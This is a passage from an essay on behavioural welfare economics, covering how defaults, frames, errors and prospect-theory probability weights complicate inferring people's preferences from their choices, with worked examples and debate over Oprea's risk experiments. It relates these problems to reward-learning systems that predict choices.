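Even with a single default, the relation may not rank the dishes for the diner in earlier sections, who takes salad on some days and pasta on others. Whether it does depends largely on why the diner's choices vary. Bernheim and Rangel treat hunger as part of what a person values, not as a frame, and a passing mood could count in the same way. If the variation is error instead, the relation doesn't rank the dishes, however often the diner picks one over the other. Bernheim and Rangel see conceptual problems with following the majority of someone's choices,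 and a later example shows how badly that can go wrong.

Economists also have to decide what counts as a frame. Bernheim and Rangel suggest imagining that a planner chooses on the person's behalf. A red car is still red if the planner picks it, so colour is part of the option. The moment at which the person made up their mind no longer applies when the planner decides, so it belongs to the frame. They accept that other economists may classify some features differently.

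### Setting suspect choices aside

The relation becomes more informative if we leave some choices out. Bernheim and Rangel would exclude a choice if the person misunderstood what was on offer. For example, American visitors to Britain sometimes step in front of traffic because they look left, which doesn't show that they want to be hit. Bernheim and Rangel call a choice a mistake if the person misunderstood the options and chooses differently when better informed. To apply this definition, an economist needs to know that the pedestrian didn't see the traffic and avoids traffic when they see it, but doesn't need to know what the pedestrian truly wants.

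Evidence of a misunderstanding can come from outside the choices. Suppose someone picks one option after hearing the alternatives described, and another after receiving part of the description in writing. If we learn that the room was too dark to read in, we would trust the first choice more. A quiz could also show that someone didn't know a crucial fact. In earlier work on addiction, Bernheim and Rangel used neuroscience to argue that drugs disrupt the brain's system for forecasting rewards when a familiar cue is present, so economists should give more weight to choices that addicts make away from those cues.

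Bernheim and Rangel point out that asking people which of their own choices should count, though simpler, only produces another choice, made in a frame of its own. Someone may plan in the morning to go to bed early and then decide at midnight to stay up. If we ask them in the morning which decision to respect, their answer may differ from the one they would give at midnight. Asking them which answer to respect would produce yet another choice, and we would need a rule for that one too.

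In a 2008 essay, the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer objected to any use of non-choice evidence to judge welfare. In their view, when economists say a policy improves someone's welfare, they mean the person would choose it. They think a brain scan therefore can't show that a choice was bad for the person who made it, and that an economist who tries to correct people's goals is acting as a kind of therapist. They could still accept the pedestrian example, since ordinary economic models allow for false beliefs. Their objection is stronger for addiction, where someone may know exactly what the drug does and take it anyway.

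Bernheim and Rangel accept only part of the position that Gul and Pesendorfer reject. They use outside evidence to remove choices from the record, but never to replace them with a measurement of happiness or brain activity. *Neural Evidence and Behavioural Welfare Economics* (Zhu, 2026) gives a reason for this restraint. Brain data can help distinguish two models of how someone decides, even when both predict the same choices, but we can't determine from any measurement which standard of welfare to use.

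### Price tags and light bulbs

Researchers can sometimes measure a bias by creating a frame in which people seem likely to choose well, then comparing their choices there with choices in the usual frame. In 2009, Raj Chetty, Adam Looney and Kory Kroft published an experiment of this kind, run at a supermarket in California. American shops usually leave sales tax off the price tag and add it at the till. For three weeks, the researchers gave about 750 products tags that included the 7.375% tax. Sales of those products fell by about 8% compared with other products and other stores.

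The new tags didn't change what anyone paid for an item, so shoppers who had already allowed for the tax should have bought the same amount. The change in purchases means that many shoppers must have been ignoring the tax. A survey suggested that most shoppers knew which goods were taxed, so the cause was probably inattention more than ignorance.

Economists call the key quantity in such a study a sufficient statistic, because it can stand in for a full model of the psychology. Here it is the response to a tax divided by the response to an equal rise in the price on the tag. If a tax cuts purchases by 2% and an equal rise in the tag price cuts them by 8%, shoppers treat the tax as if it were a quarter of its real size. We can estimate their loss without knowing whether they forgot the tax or found the arithmetic tedious, but we have to assume that they choose well when the tag shows the full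 price.

Hunt Allcott and Dmitry Taubinsky applied the same idea to light bulbs in 2015. They gave participants in an online experiment $10 to spend and asked them to choose between fluorescent and incandescent bulbs at various prices. They then told some participants how much each kind costs to run and how long it lasts, and asked everyone to choose again. The information raised the average amount people would pay for the fluorescent bulbs by about $2.30. In a second experiment, giving shoppers information in stores had no clear effect on what they bought.

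Allcott and Taubinsky treated the informed choices as the better guide to welfare. They concluded that a moderate subsidy for efficient bulbs might make buyers better off, but that a lack of information or attention didn't justify banning incandescent ones. A ban would also affect people who know the running costs and still prefer the old bulbs.

Both studies depend on one frame being better than the other. That is easy to argue when only one frame shows shoppers the full price. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, point out that when the frames are different defaults, usually neither is better. For example, a diner who finds pasta on the tray is no better informed than one who finds salad.

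### Swapping the default

The cafeteria's manager can still learn something by changing the default. With salad on the tray, the diner takes it at 73% of lunches. Suppose the manager makes pasta the default and the salad share falls to 50%. As before, $d$ is the reward of salad minus the reward of pasta, $b$ is the pull of the default, and $\beta$ is 1. If the default adds the same pull to whichever dish is on the tray, then:

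$$d + b = \ln\frac{0.73}{0.27} \approx 1 \qquad\qquad d - b = \ln\frac{0.50}{0.50} = 0$$

Adding the two equations gives $d = 0.5$, and subtracting them gives $b = 0.5$. The diner prefers salad, but only half as strongly as the original record suggested. The diner would choose salad at about 62% of lunches if neither dish were the default.

The second default has done what more lunches with the first one couldn't. It hasn't removed the need for assumptions, though, because the impossibility theorem covers behaviour under every default. The calculation assumes that the pull is equally strong in both directions. If salad has a pull of $b_s$ when it is on the tray and pasta has a pull of $b_p$, there are two equations and three unknowns:

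| Pull of salad, $b_s$ | Pull of pasta, $b_p$ | Reward difference, $d$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |

All three rows predict 73% and 50% exactly. If we assume only that being on the tray never makes a dish less likely to be chosen, $d$ must lie between 0 and 1. The manager then knows that the diner likes salad at least as much as pasta, which was impossible to tell from the original record.

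The calculation also assumes that the pull adds to the reward. Suppose instead that the diner sometimes eats what is on the tray without looking up, and otherwise follows the Boltzmann formula with no bias. The two shares differ by 23 percentage points, so the diner must be inattentive at 23% of lunches. At the other 77%, they take salad 65% of the time, because $0.50/0.77 \approx 0.65$. This implies a reward difference of 0.62 instead of 0.5. Both models imply that the diner prefers salad, and both fit the two shares perfectly, so we can't use predictive accuracy to choose between them.

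### When the default carries information

A more serious failure occurs if the diner can learn something about the food from the default. Suppose the diner knows that the kitchen puts its fresher dish on the tray. A diner who takes salad more often when it is on the tray may then be choosing well every time. The tray isn't a frame in this case, because it changes how much the diner has reason to value each dish.

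Suppose that making pasta the default lowers the salad share to 38%. The log odds of choosing salad are then about 1 on salad days and −0.5 on pasta days. A learner that treats the tray as a frame infers that $d$ is 0.25 and $b$ is 0.75, so it recommends salad every day. But if the diner is responding to freshness, they prefer pasta by 0.5 on pasta days, and the learner's recommendation is wrong on those days.

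The diner might also be wrong about the kitchen. If the manager chooses the default by tossing a coin, the tray is no evidence of freshness, and the diner is mistaken to respond to it. The diner would choose the same lunches in either case, so to tell the cases apart, the manager would have to find out what the diner believes about the tray and whether that belief is true.

Frame separability is Goldin and Reck's term for the assumption that the frame doesn't affect preferences. Their example of a violation is someone who chooses ice cream in summer and hot chocolate in winter. The season isn't a frame, because it changes what the person wants as well as what they choose.

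### What defaults show about saving

Goldin and Reck studied the same problem across many people who each chose only once. Their data came from a large American company where new employees had to sign up for the 401(k) retirement plan until April 1998. After that, the company enrolled them automatically unless they opted out. Participation was 49.1% under the old rule and 85.9% under the new one.

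They made four assumptions:

- The default doesn't change whether an employee prefers to enrol.
- Employees hired before and after the change are otherwise comparable.
- Anyone who would make the same choice under both rules prefers that choice.
- The default never pushes anyone away from itself.

It follows that the 49.1% who signed up when they had to would also have stayed in under automatic enrolment. Similarly, the 14.1% who opted out would not have signed up under the old rule. Together, these groups make up the 63.2% of employees whom the default doesn't affect. Among them, the share who prefer to enrol is:

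$$\frac{0.491}{0.491 + 0.141} \approx 77.7\%$$

The remaining 36.8% follow the default whichever option it is, so their choices don't show what they want. The share of the whole workforce that prefers to enrol could be anywhere from 49.1%, if none of them do, to 85.9%, if all of them do. To narrow this range, Goldin and Reck had to make an assumption about why people follow the default.

| Assumption about employees who follow the default | Share of all employees who prefer to enrol |
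|---|---|
| None | 49.1% to 85.9% |
| They have the same preferences as everyone else | 77.7% |
| They have the same preferences as others of similar pay, age, sex and race | 75.0% |
| They follow it when little is at stake for them | 69.2% |

The estimate in the second row is probably too high. In groups where more employees ignored the default, a larger share of those employees preferred to enrol, which suggests that people who follow the default are less keen on saving. Under all three stronger assumptions, though, a clear majority prefers to enrol.

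Goldin and Reck considered whether employees might have taken the default as advice, as the diner might with the tray. If so, employees hired under the old rule should have moved towards contributing 3% of salary, the rate the company had chosen for automatic enrolment. They didn't, which makes it less likely that the default carried much information, although new employees may have been more inclined to trust it than those hired earlier.

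The third assumption is harder to check because comparing two defaults can reveal a bias only if the bias affects choices differently under each. If someone declines to enrol under both because they put too much weight on spending now, the method records a preference for not saving.

Without the fourth assumption, a majority can prefer an option that most people reject under every frame the researcher observes. Suppose 40% of people choose an option only when it is the default, another 40% choose it only when it isn't, and 20% never choose it. Then 40% choose the option whether or not it is the default. But if everyone whose choice depends on the default prefers the option, 80% of people want it.

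Goldin and Reck also suggest looking for something that changes how strongly the frame affects people without changing what they want, such as time pressure. They illustrate this with invented figures for customers deciding whether to share their data with a company. Suppose that under time pressure, 40% share when they have to opt in and 65% when they have to opt out. Without time pressure, the figures are 45% and 50%. By the same calculation as before, removing the time pressure raises the proportion of customers whom the default doesn't affect from 75% to 95%, and the proportion who share their data under both rules from 40% to 45%. The people whom a frame affects can therefore have quite different preferences from those it doesn't affect. In this example, only a quarter of the 20% who stop following the default want to share their data, compared with 53% of those who never followed it.

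### Inferring welfare through a model of error

Other economists prefer to specify how people turn preferences into choices, including their mistakes, and then infer the preferences that would have produced the observed choices. Ariel Rubinstein and Yuval Salant developed this approach, and Paola Manzini and Marco Mariotti have argued for it over model-free methods. It is the economists' version of inverting an observation model, and the additive default effect and the inattentive diner are two small examples.

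A model of how people choose can let us infer more from a choice than the unambiguous choice relation does. Suppose a voter reads down a ballot and picks the first candidate who seems good enough. If they pick the second of three names, we can infer that they found the first unacceptable, but we learn nothing about the third, which they never read. If the voter instead reads the whole list and picks the best candidate, the same vote shows that they prefer the second candidate to both others. Goldin and Reck warn that conclusions about welfare often depend on which model a researcher picks, and that choice data may barely distinguish between the models.

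Masatlioglu and Vu (2025), in *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking*, give a striking example of how much a model can change the answer. In their model, a person deliberates with probability $\alpha$ and takes the best option. Otherwise they choose intuitively, with probabilities proportional to a weight $w$ that reflects things like how familiar or noticeable each option is. The probability of choosing $x$ from menu $S$ is:

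$$\rho(x,S) = (1-\alpha)\,\frac{w(x)}{\sum_{y \in S} w(y)} + \alpha\,\mathbb{1}[x \text{ is the best option in } S]$$

The last term is $\alpha$ if $x$ is the best option and 0 otherwise. The paper's example has four options, which we can think of as lentils, pizza, a burger and noodles. The researcher has seen choices from menus of two or three dishes. Lentils do worst on every menu that includes them:

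| Dishes on the menu | Lentils | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Lentils and one other | 40% | 60% |
| Lentils and two others | 31% | 34% each |
| All four (predicted) | 28% | 24% each |

Masatlioglu and Vu's model implies that lentils are the best of the four dishes. The person deliberates a fifth of the time and then always picks lentils if they are available. The rest of the time, the person usually overlooks lentils, which have a weight of only 0.1, compared with 0.3 for each of the other dishes. Anyone who judged by frequency would conclude that lentils are the person's least favourite dish. The unambiguous choice relation would not rank any of the dishes above another, because the person sometimes chooses each of them.

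The evidence for this is how the odds change as the menu grows. With only lentils and pizza, the odds of choosing lentils over pizza are 40 to 60, or 0.67. Adding a burger raises them to about 0.92. Under the Boltzmann model, a third dish would leave the odds unchanged. In the dual-system model, the burger takes a share of the intuitive choices from both dishes but doesn't affect the deliberate choices, which all go to lentils. The dual-system model also makes a testable prediction that lentils will become the most popular dish when all four are on the menu.

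If the prediction succeeded, it would support the idea that two processes produce the choices, but it wouldn't show that the deliberate one reveals what the person values. Masatlioglu and Vu note that the same formula could describe someone who follows a recommended ranking with probability $\alpha$ and otherwise chooses at random according to the weights. If the ranking comes from a leaflet about healthy eating, lentils may be at the top even though the diner prefers something else. The two readings predict the same choices from every menu but differ on which lunch is better for the diner.

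This limits what we can infer from the model's predictive success. Masatlioglu and Vu report that it outperforms logit and several other standard models on data about choices between rewards at different times. The argument from predictive accuracy would therefore favour it over logit, but a learner that adopted it would still need a reason to treat deliberate choices as the better guide to welfare.

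### Judges and their predictions

Even when a choice depends on a forecast that researchers can check, they need assumptions to tell mistakes from preferences. American judges, for example, often decide whether to release defendants before trial partly by predicting whether they will fail to return to court. In a 2024 paper, Ashesh Rambachan worked out what researchers have to assume to conclude from such decisions that a judge predicts badly.

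Suppose a judge releases older defendants who have a 30% risk of failing to appear in court, but detains younger ones with a 20% risk. The judge may be overestimating the risk from younger defendants, or may predict both risks correctly and consider it worse to detain an older person. The decisions are consistent with both explanations, just as the diner's lunches could reflect either taste or habit.

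Rambachan's solution requires the researcher to specify some characteristics that may affect the judge's predictions but not how much the judge minds each kind of error. If age is one of them, the judge in the example has made a mistake, but if the judge may care about age directly, the pattern doesn't prove a mistake. The researcher also needs to estimate how detained defendants would have behaved if released, since nobody observes this. To do so, Rambachan relied on courts assigning cases to judges more or less at random, which means that stricter and more lenient judges see similar defendants.

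With these assumptions, Rambachan estimated that at least 20% of judges in New York City made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. The estimate's accuracy depends on correctly deciding which characteristics a judge may legitimately care about, and better forecasts of the judges' decisions wouldn't help to settle that.

### Whether there is a preference to recover

All these methods except the unambiguous choice relation look for a preference behind inconsistent choices. Infante and colleagues doubt that such a preference always exists. They call the search for it preference purification, which means working out what someone would have chosen if their reasoning hadn't gone wrong. They argue that this treats each of us as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. Economists have plenty of theories about the shell, but they assume the agent inside is rational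 without offering a psychological account of it.

One example they criticize is another cafeteria, made famous by Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler, where customers tend to take whatever the director displays most prominently. Sunstein and Thaler said that if the display has a significant effect, customers' true preferences "do not formally exist". But they also wanted the director to make people better off by their own judgement, and described bad decisions as ones that people wouldn't make if they had full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control.

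Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are plainly mistakes. A household makes one if it buys electricity from the more expensive of two suppliers, because the electricity is identical and people prefer to pay less. In the mug experiment, by contrast, we can't tell whether \$7.12 is too high or \$3.12 is too low, even though being given a mug doesn't seem a good reason to value it at more than twice as much. They also discuss a study in which workers chose snacks for delivery a week later. Workers were more likely to pick unhealthy snacks if they chose in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier, whatever time of day the snack would arrive. Even if a worker thought harder about the choice, they might not be able to work out how much they should like apples.

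If they are right, premise 1 of the argument from predictive accuracy fails in such cases. Both that premise and the calculation with the swapped default assume that a person has a reward that affects the probability of each choice. If the diner has no settled view about salad and pasta, then 0.5 is just the midpoint between the figures from two sets of lunches.

Douglas Bernheim agrees with part of this. He doubts that people have ready-made preferences, and thinks they weigh considerations when they have to choose, sometimes differently in different contexts. But Bernheim and Rangel's method doesn't need an inner agent. They say that choices guide us "because they are choices, not because they reflect something else". In their method, utility functions help economists predict what people will do, but play no direct part in judging what is good for them. For a student whose two valuations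 matched the medians, their method implies only that the mug is worth between \$3.12 and \$7.12.

Robert Sugden instead favours judging policies by the opportunities they give people, whether or not those people have coherent preferences. *In defense of behavioral welfare economics* (Bernheim, 2021) replies to Sugden's criticisms and points out limitations in his alternative. The unambiguous choice relation avoids the charge of inventing an inner agent, but only by leaving the hardest cases open. For example, it doesn't settle whether an employer should order apples or chocolate bars for workers whose choice depends on the time of day.

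Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above*, defends preference purification by arguing that it can rest on structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, instead of on an idealised reasoner inside the person. This would explain why a student with two prices for the same mug has a reason to revise at least one. It wouldn't explain which one, since the student could become consistent by settling on \$3.12, \$7.12 or any price in between.

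## Risky choice as a test case

Gambles should be an easy case for a value learner. In most experiments on risk, the researchers tell participants every payoff and probability, so a learner doesn't have to infer what the participants believed about the options. The datasets are large enough to train neural networks on. Economists have a theory that describes people's choices between gambles fairly well, but they disagree about whether to use it when giving advice.

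### Two theories of one gamble

Under expected utility theory, a gamble is worth the average value of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

$$\sum_i p_i\,u(x_i)$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of outcome $x_i$, and $u(x_i)$ is how much the person values that outcome. Economists usually assume that $u$ flattens as wealth grows, because an extra \$100 matters less to a rich person. This flattening makes people averse to risk. Many economists treat the theory as a standard for good decisions even where people don't follow it.

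Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed prospect theory in 1979 to describe what people actually do, and revised it in 1992 as cumulative prospect theory. It differs from expected utility in three ways:

- **Reference dependence:** people value gains and losses compared with a reference point, usually what they have now, instead of valuing their total wealth.
- **Loss aversion:** a loss counts for more than a gain of the same size. Someone who counts losses double will refuse an even chance of winning \$15 or losing \$10.
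- **Probability weighting:** people act as if small probabilities were larger than they are, and large ones smaller.

The revised theory is "cumulative" because it weights the probability of doing at least as well (or as badly) as each outcome. If a gamble has only one prize, this is just the weight on the probability of winning:

$$w(p) = \frac{p^{\gamma}}{\left(p^{\gamma} + (1-p)^{\gamma}\right)^{1/\gamma}}$$

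In 1992, Tversky and Kahneman estimated $\gamma$ to be 0.61 for gains, which gives a 10% chance a weight of 0.186 and a 90% chance a weight of 0.712.

Suppose someone can have either \$4 or a 10% chance of \$25, and that every dollar counts equally to them when the sums are this small. Under expected utility, the gamble is worth \$2.50, so they should take the \$4. Under prospect theory, they act as if it were worth $0.186 \times 25$, or about \$4.66, so they gamble. If the choice is between a sure \$20 and a 90% chance of \$25, the choices reverse. The gamble is worth \$22.50 under expected utility, so they should gamble, but under prospect theory they act as if it were worth only \$17.79 and take the \$20.

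Putting these values into the Boltzmann formula turns either theory into an observation model. With $\beta$ set to 1 per dollar, the expected utility model predicts that the person will choose the 10% gamble over \$4 about 18% of the time, and the prospect theory model predicts 66%. If people choose the gamble about two-thirds of the time, the prospect theory model predicts their choices far better.

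### Taste, error or noise

Suppose we ask the person many times what the 10% gamble is worth to them, and their answers average \$4.66. We could explain this in at least three ways.

The extra weight on long shots may reflect the person's tastes. Perhaps they enjoy hoping for the \$25 and would still want the gamble after thinking it over. If so, the weights belong in the reward, and the gamble really is worth \$4.66 to them.

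The weights may instead be an error. In that case, the person cares only about the money but handles small probabilities badly, as they might misjudge a distance. If we remove the weights, the gamble is worth \$2.50.

Or the question may be hard enough that some answers are close to guesses. If a quarter of the answers are guesses spread evenly between \$0 and \$25, they average \$12.50, and the rest must average about \$2.05 for the overall mean to be \$4.66. The person would then be slightly averse to risk, even though their average answer suggests they like it. If only a tenth are guesses, the rest average \$3.79. Under this explanation, we therefore need to know how often people guess to infer their attitude to risk.

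An adviser's recommendation depends on the explanation:

| Explanation of the \$4.66 | Value of the gamble | If offered \$4 instead | If offered \$2.25 instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taste for long shots | \$4.66 | Keep the gamble | Keep the gamble |
| Error about probabilities | \$2.50 | Take the money | Keep the gamble |
| A quarter of answers are guesses | \$2.05 | Take the money | Take the money |

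The taste and error explanations use the same formula to predict choices, so they get the same score on any dataset. The guessing explanation predicts more scattered answers, which a learner could detect with enough repeated answers.

### Describing with one theory, advising with another

Decision analysts ask people about gambles to measure how much they value different outcomes, then recommend the option with the highest expected utility. They have traditionally assumed expected utility in both steps. In *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use of Expected Utility* (2001), Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker keep expected utility for the recommendation but use prospect theory to interpret the answers.

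An analyst can ask what sure sum would be as good as a given gamble, or what chance of winning would make a gamble as good as a given sure sum. Under expected utility, these two standard questions should yield the same values, but in practice they differ systematically.

For example, suppose someone values every dollar equally, so \$42 is worth 0.42 on a scale where \$0 is worth 0 and \$100 is worth 1. Suppose they also answer questions exactly as prospect theory with the 1992 estimates predicts.

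| Question | Answer | Value of \$42, assuming expected utility | Value of \$42, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| What sure sum is as good as a 50% chance of \$100? | \$42 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| What chance of \$100 is as good as a sure \$42? | 70% | 0.70 | 0.42 |

The correction in the top row replaces the 50% chance with its weight, 0.42. In the bottom row, the person treats the \$42 as already theirs, so failing to win feels like losing it. If $u$ is the value of \$42, winning gains them $1-u$ and failing to win costs them $u$. Under the 1992 estimates, a 70% chance of a gain has a weight of 0.534, a 30% chance of a loss has a weight of 0.328, and losses count 2.25 times as much as gains. The person is indifferent when:

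$$0.534\,(1-u) = 2.25 \times 0.328\,u$$

This gives $u = 0.42$. Bleichrodt and colleagues report an experiment in which their corrections removed the discrepancy between the two methods. They intended the corrections for cases where the analyst can't go back over the answers with the person.

The same arithmetic is harder to defend when it guides a medical decision. Suppose a patient with a chronic illness would risk a possibly fatal operation only if the chance of a complete cure were at least 90%. With full health worth 1 and death worth 0, an analyst who assumes expected utility concludes that life with the illness is worth 0.90. The corrected figure is 0.65. If the operation succeeds 80% of the time, the uncorrected figure implies that the patient should refuse it, and the corrected one that they should have it. But the patient has already said that 80% isn't enough. The corrected advice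 is better only if their extra aversion to loss is a mistake, and making the answers to two kinds of question agree can't show that it is.

Peter Wakker, one of the paper's authors, does regard it as a mistake. In *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality* (Wakker, 2025), he describes the corrections as a way to recover people's "true tastes" from irrational choices. He also points out that Kahneman and Tversky wrote in 1979 that departures from expected utility lead to "normatively unacceptable consequences".

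### What insurance is worth

Insurance raises the same problem with larger sums. Harrison and Ng (2016), in *Evaluating the Expected Welfare Gain from Insurance*, measure how much a policy benefits someone by comparing its premium with its value to them, given their attitude to risk and their beliefs about the possible loss. They extend the method to people who are "optimistic" or "pessimistic" about losses, meaning they give bad outcomes too little or too much weight.

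The answer can depend heavily on the model. In an example from *Insurance*, a set of teaching notes, a \$1,000,000 house has a 1 in 1,000 chance of burning down, and full cover costs \$1,100. The notes use a value curve in which a loss of $x$ dollars counts in proportion to $x^{0.8}$, so a loss ten times as large feels only 6.3 times as bad. The table compares two versions of expected utility with this curve, both on its own and combined with Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 probability weights for losses.

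| Model of the homeowner | Most the cover is worth | Gain from buying at \$1,100 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility, every dollar equal | \$1,000 | −\$100 |
| Expected utility, logarithmic, total wealth of \$1.5 million | \$1,647 | \$547 |
| Prospect theory without probability weights | \$178 | −\$922 |
| Prospect theory with probability weights | \$2,549 | \$1,449 |

Loss aversion makes no difference here, because both the premium and the fire are losses.

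Suppose the homeowner buys the cover and the model in the bottom row predicts their choices best. A learner that treats everything in that model as a preference estimates that they gained \$1,449. One that removes only the probability weights estimates a loss of \$922, and one that also straightens the value curve estimates a loss of \$100. The two departures from expected utility partly cancel, since the homeowner exaggerates the chance of a fire but underrates how bad it would be. Correcting only one can therefore give a worse estimate than correcting neither. If logarithmic utility is the right standard, the uncorrected estimate is off by \$902, and the estimate with only the probability weights removed is off by \$1,469.

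In a laboratory experiment, Harrison and Ng also estimated people's risk preferences from their choices between lotteries, then used those preferences to judge the same people's insurance decisions. Many of the decisions lowered expected welfare, and the share of people who bought a policy was a poor guide to whether it benefited them. This method treats the lottery choices as more reliable evidence of what people want than the insurance decisions.

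### Gambles without the risk

Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, questioned whether lottery choices deserve that trust. He asked people to value sets of 100 boxes containing money. In one set, 10 boxes held \$25 each and 90 were empty. In the lottery version, a participant received the contents of one random box. In the other version, which Oprea calls a mirror, they received the total in all the boxes divided by 100, which is \$2.50 for certain. Someone who values that mirror at \$5 has made a mistake, because there is no risk to like or dislike.

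Across all versions of the experiment, 673 people each valued 12 lotteries and their mirrors. Most worked through a list of choices between the boxes and a sure sum that rose a dollar at a time, and the point where they switched was taken as their valuation. They valued the lotteries as prospect theory predicts, overvaluing small chances of a gain, undervaluing large ones, and doing the opposite with losses. Researchers call this the fourfold pattern.

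In the main experiment, the fourfold pattern was 97% as strong in the mirrors as in the lotteries, and apparent loss aversion was 80% as strong. In one task, 50 boxes each took away \$10 and 50 each paid a larger sum. When that sum was \$14, the mirror paid \$2 for certain, yet people often turned down sure gains like this as if they were avoiding a risky bet. People who departed most from expected value in the mirrors also tended to do so in the lotteries (correlation 0.68). Only 14% of people showed the fourfold pattern in the lotteries but not in the mirrors.

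Simplifying the arithmetic by using 4 boxes instead of 100 made little difference. Students with more training and five times the pay still showed the pattern, but the mirror effects were 82% as strong as the lottery effects for the fourfold pattern and 54% as strong for loss aversion. Replacing the list of choices with another standard way of asking for valuations changed the answers about four times as much as removing the risk did. A real taste for risk shouldn't depend so much on how the experimenter asks.

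Oprea concluded that these patterns come largely from shortcuts people take when an option is hard to value, and that economists should ignore the patterns when judging welfare. He didn't claim that people have no real attitudes to risk or loss. He also noted that telling people a lottery's expected value seems to change their valuations very little. He explained that they would still have to work out how they feel about the risk, but a defender of the taste explanation could cite the same finding.

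### How confused were the participants?

Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025) reanalysed Oprea's data in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity: Comment* and attributed the results to a confusing design. Three-quarters of participants had made at least one error on the comprehension questions about the payments. Among the rest, the median valuation of each mirror was at or near its expected value, while the lottery valuations still followed prospect theory.

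Uri Simonsohn reports on Data Colada, a blog about research methods, that 21% of Oprea's participants gave incoherent valuations, such as paying more for a 10% chance of \$25 than for a 90% chance. In earlier studies, about 3% did. Even among Oprea's participants who made no errors on the questions, 12.4% gave incoherent valuations.

Simonsohn also argues that careless answers can resemble the pattern prospect theory predicts. Someone who picks a random sum between \$0 and \$25 will usually overvalue a gamble worth \$2.50 and undervalue one worth \$22.50. They will do the same with the mirrors, which could produce the correlation between the two tasks even if people don't think about them in the same way.

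In *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, Oprea answered that the result for the error-free quarter depends on using medians. That group's mean valuations of the mirrors still departed from expected value in the direction prospect theory predicts, and about 75% of its individual departures were in that direction. The correlation between lotteries and mirrors also remained about as strong. Oprea added that the questions were meant to teach people the rules, and that on the questions about mirrors that could reveal confusion over payment, the error rate fell by more than half from start to finish.

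The 75% figure is weaker evidence of a systematic shortcut than it looks, because careless errors would also fall mostly in one direction. If people answered at random between \$0 and \$25, about 90% of their errors on the \$2.50 mirror would be too high.

Simonsohn (2025), in *[125] "Complexity" 2*, defended the medians and showed that the means describe few people. Only about 3% of the error-free participants gave a valuation near the mean for the \$2.50 mirror. He thinks the most informative measure is the share of people who behave as each theory predicts. By that measure, most error-free participants valued lotteries as prospect theory predicts and mirrors at expected value, though some showed the prospect theory pattern in mirrors.

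Experiments with simple choices between two options avoid much of this problem, because random answers pull the results towards 50% instead of towards the middle of a price list, but their findings conflict. One follow-up that Oprea cites, by Ferdinand Vieider, found nearly identical choices for lotteries and mirrors, while another, by George Wu, one of the comment's authors, found large differences.

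Wakker accepts that mirrors can produce these patterns but denies that this counts against prospect theory. Kahneman and Tversky based the theory on general principles of perception, such as people's greater sensitivity to changes than to levels, so they would have expected similar behaviour in riskless tasks. Wakker and Oprea agree that the distortions shouldn't count towards welfare. But Wakker would keep prospect theory in the observation model, because an analyst must be able to describe a distortion to remove it.

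### Testing people who understood the task

The largest later study is *When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026), with more than 4,000 participants and 74,000 decisions. It examined small-stakes risk aversion and the common ratio effect, which probability weighting can explain.

For example, many people prefer \$23 for sure to an 80% chance of \$30, but prefer a 16% chance of \$30 to a 20% chance of \$23. The second choice is the first with both probabilities divided by five, so under expected utility people should choose the same way in both. With the 1992 weights, the 80% chance of \$30 is worth \$18.22, less than the sure \$23. The 16% chance of \$30 is worth \$7.02, more than the \$6.00 for the 20% chance of \$23.

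The participants chose between bags of coloured tickets. In the risky tasks, the payment depended on which ticket they drew. In the riskless tasks, every ticket in a bag paid the same amount, but participants had to calculate it from a formula. In the main experiment, they also filled in a table of each colour's probability and payment, so the researchers could tell who had misunderstood a task.

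When a sure sum was available, people chose it 74% of the time, although someone who cared only about expected value would have done so 50% of the time. People who filled in the table correctly chose it 75% of the time, so misunderstanding didn't explain the result. Both patterns also appeared in the riskless tasks, as Oprea's work would suggest. But they shrank sharply among people who understood that those tasks involved no risk, while remaining strong in the risky tasks. Bernheim and colleagues attribute what remained of the patterns in the riskless tasks to causes that don't imply mistakes in the risky choices.

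This weakens the case for treating the risky choices as errors, but it doesn't show that people chose well. In the riskless tasks, where one option was always worth more, the tables didn't reveal many of the choices that were plainly wrong. The researchers also tried using people's confidence to find mistakes. The confidence ratings implied that the absence of risk aversion was a mistake, whereas the comparison with riskless tasks had implied that the risk aversion was. But people often reported low confidence only because they didn't know whether they would be lucky.

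As of 2026, the riskless tasks haven't established that prospect theory mainly describes mistakes. Bernheim and colleagues doubt that anyone could prove a person's objective wrong if the person understands all the consequences and chooses the option that best meets it. Their definition of a person's objectives allows attitudes to risk that expected utility theory rules out. Someone who knows that the ticket has a one in ten chance of paying \$25, and still prefers it to \$4, may not be making a mistake.

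### What better predictions could settle

Better predictions could help separate noise from the other explanations, because guesses vary more than consistent answers do. This matters for the large online datasets, where Thomas et al. found that much of what networks learn about gambles resembles noise.

Researchers could also test whether weights fitted to one kind of question predict answers to another. If the weights change with the kind of question, they are unlikely to reflect a stable taste. Weights that stay the same could still reflect a stable error rather than a stable taste, since people can make the same mistake every time, as they do with some optical illusions.

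With a perfect predictor of risky choices, an adviser would therefore know that the patient will refuse the operation and the homeowner will buy the insurance. To advise either of them to choose differently, the adviser would also need a reason to think that the way they weigh probabilities and losses is mistaken.

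## Prediction when the situation is changed

An adviser who talks a patient into an operation and a pantry that starts ordering bigger bags of Doritos both change the situation in which people choose. Such changes matter for premise 4 of the argument from predictive accuracy, which is that a reward accurate where the learner gathered its data stays accurate where the learner will act. Held-out choices rarely test this premise because they usually come from the same situation as the choices used for fitting.

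An intervention is a change to the situation. A part of a model is invariant if it stays the same when someone intervenes. A learner that acts on an inferred reward needs that reward to be invariant under its own interventions.

### Which relationships survive a change

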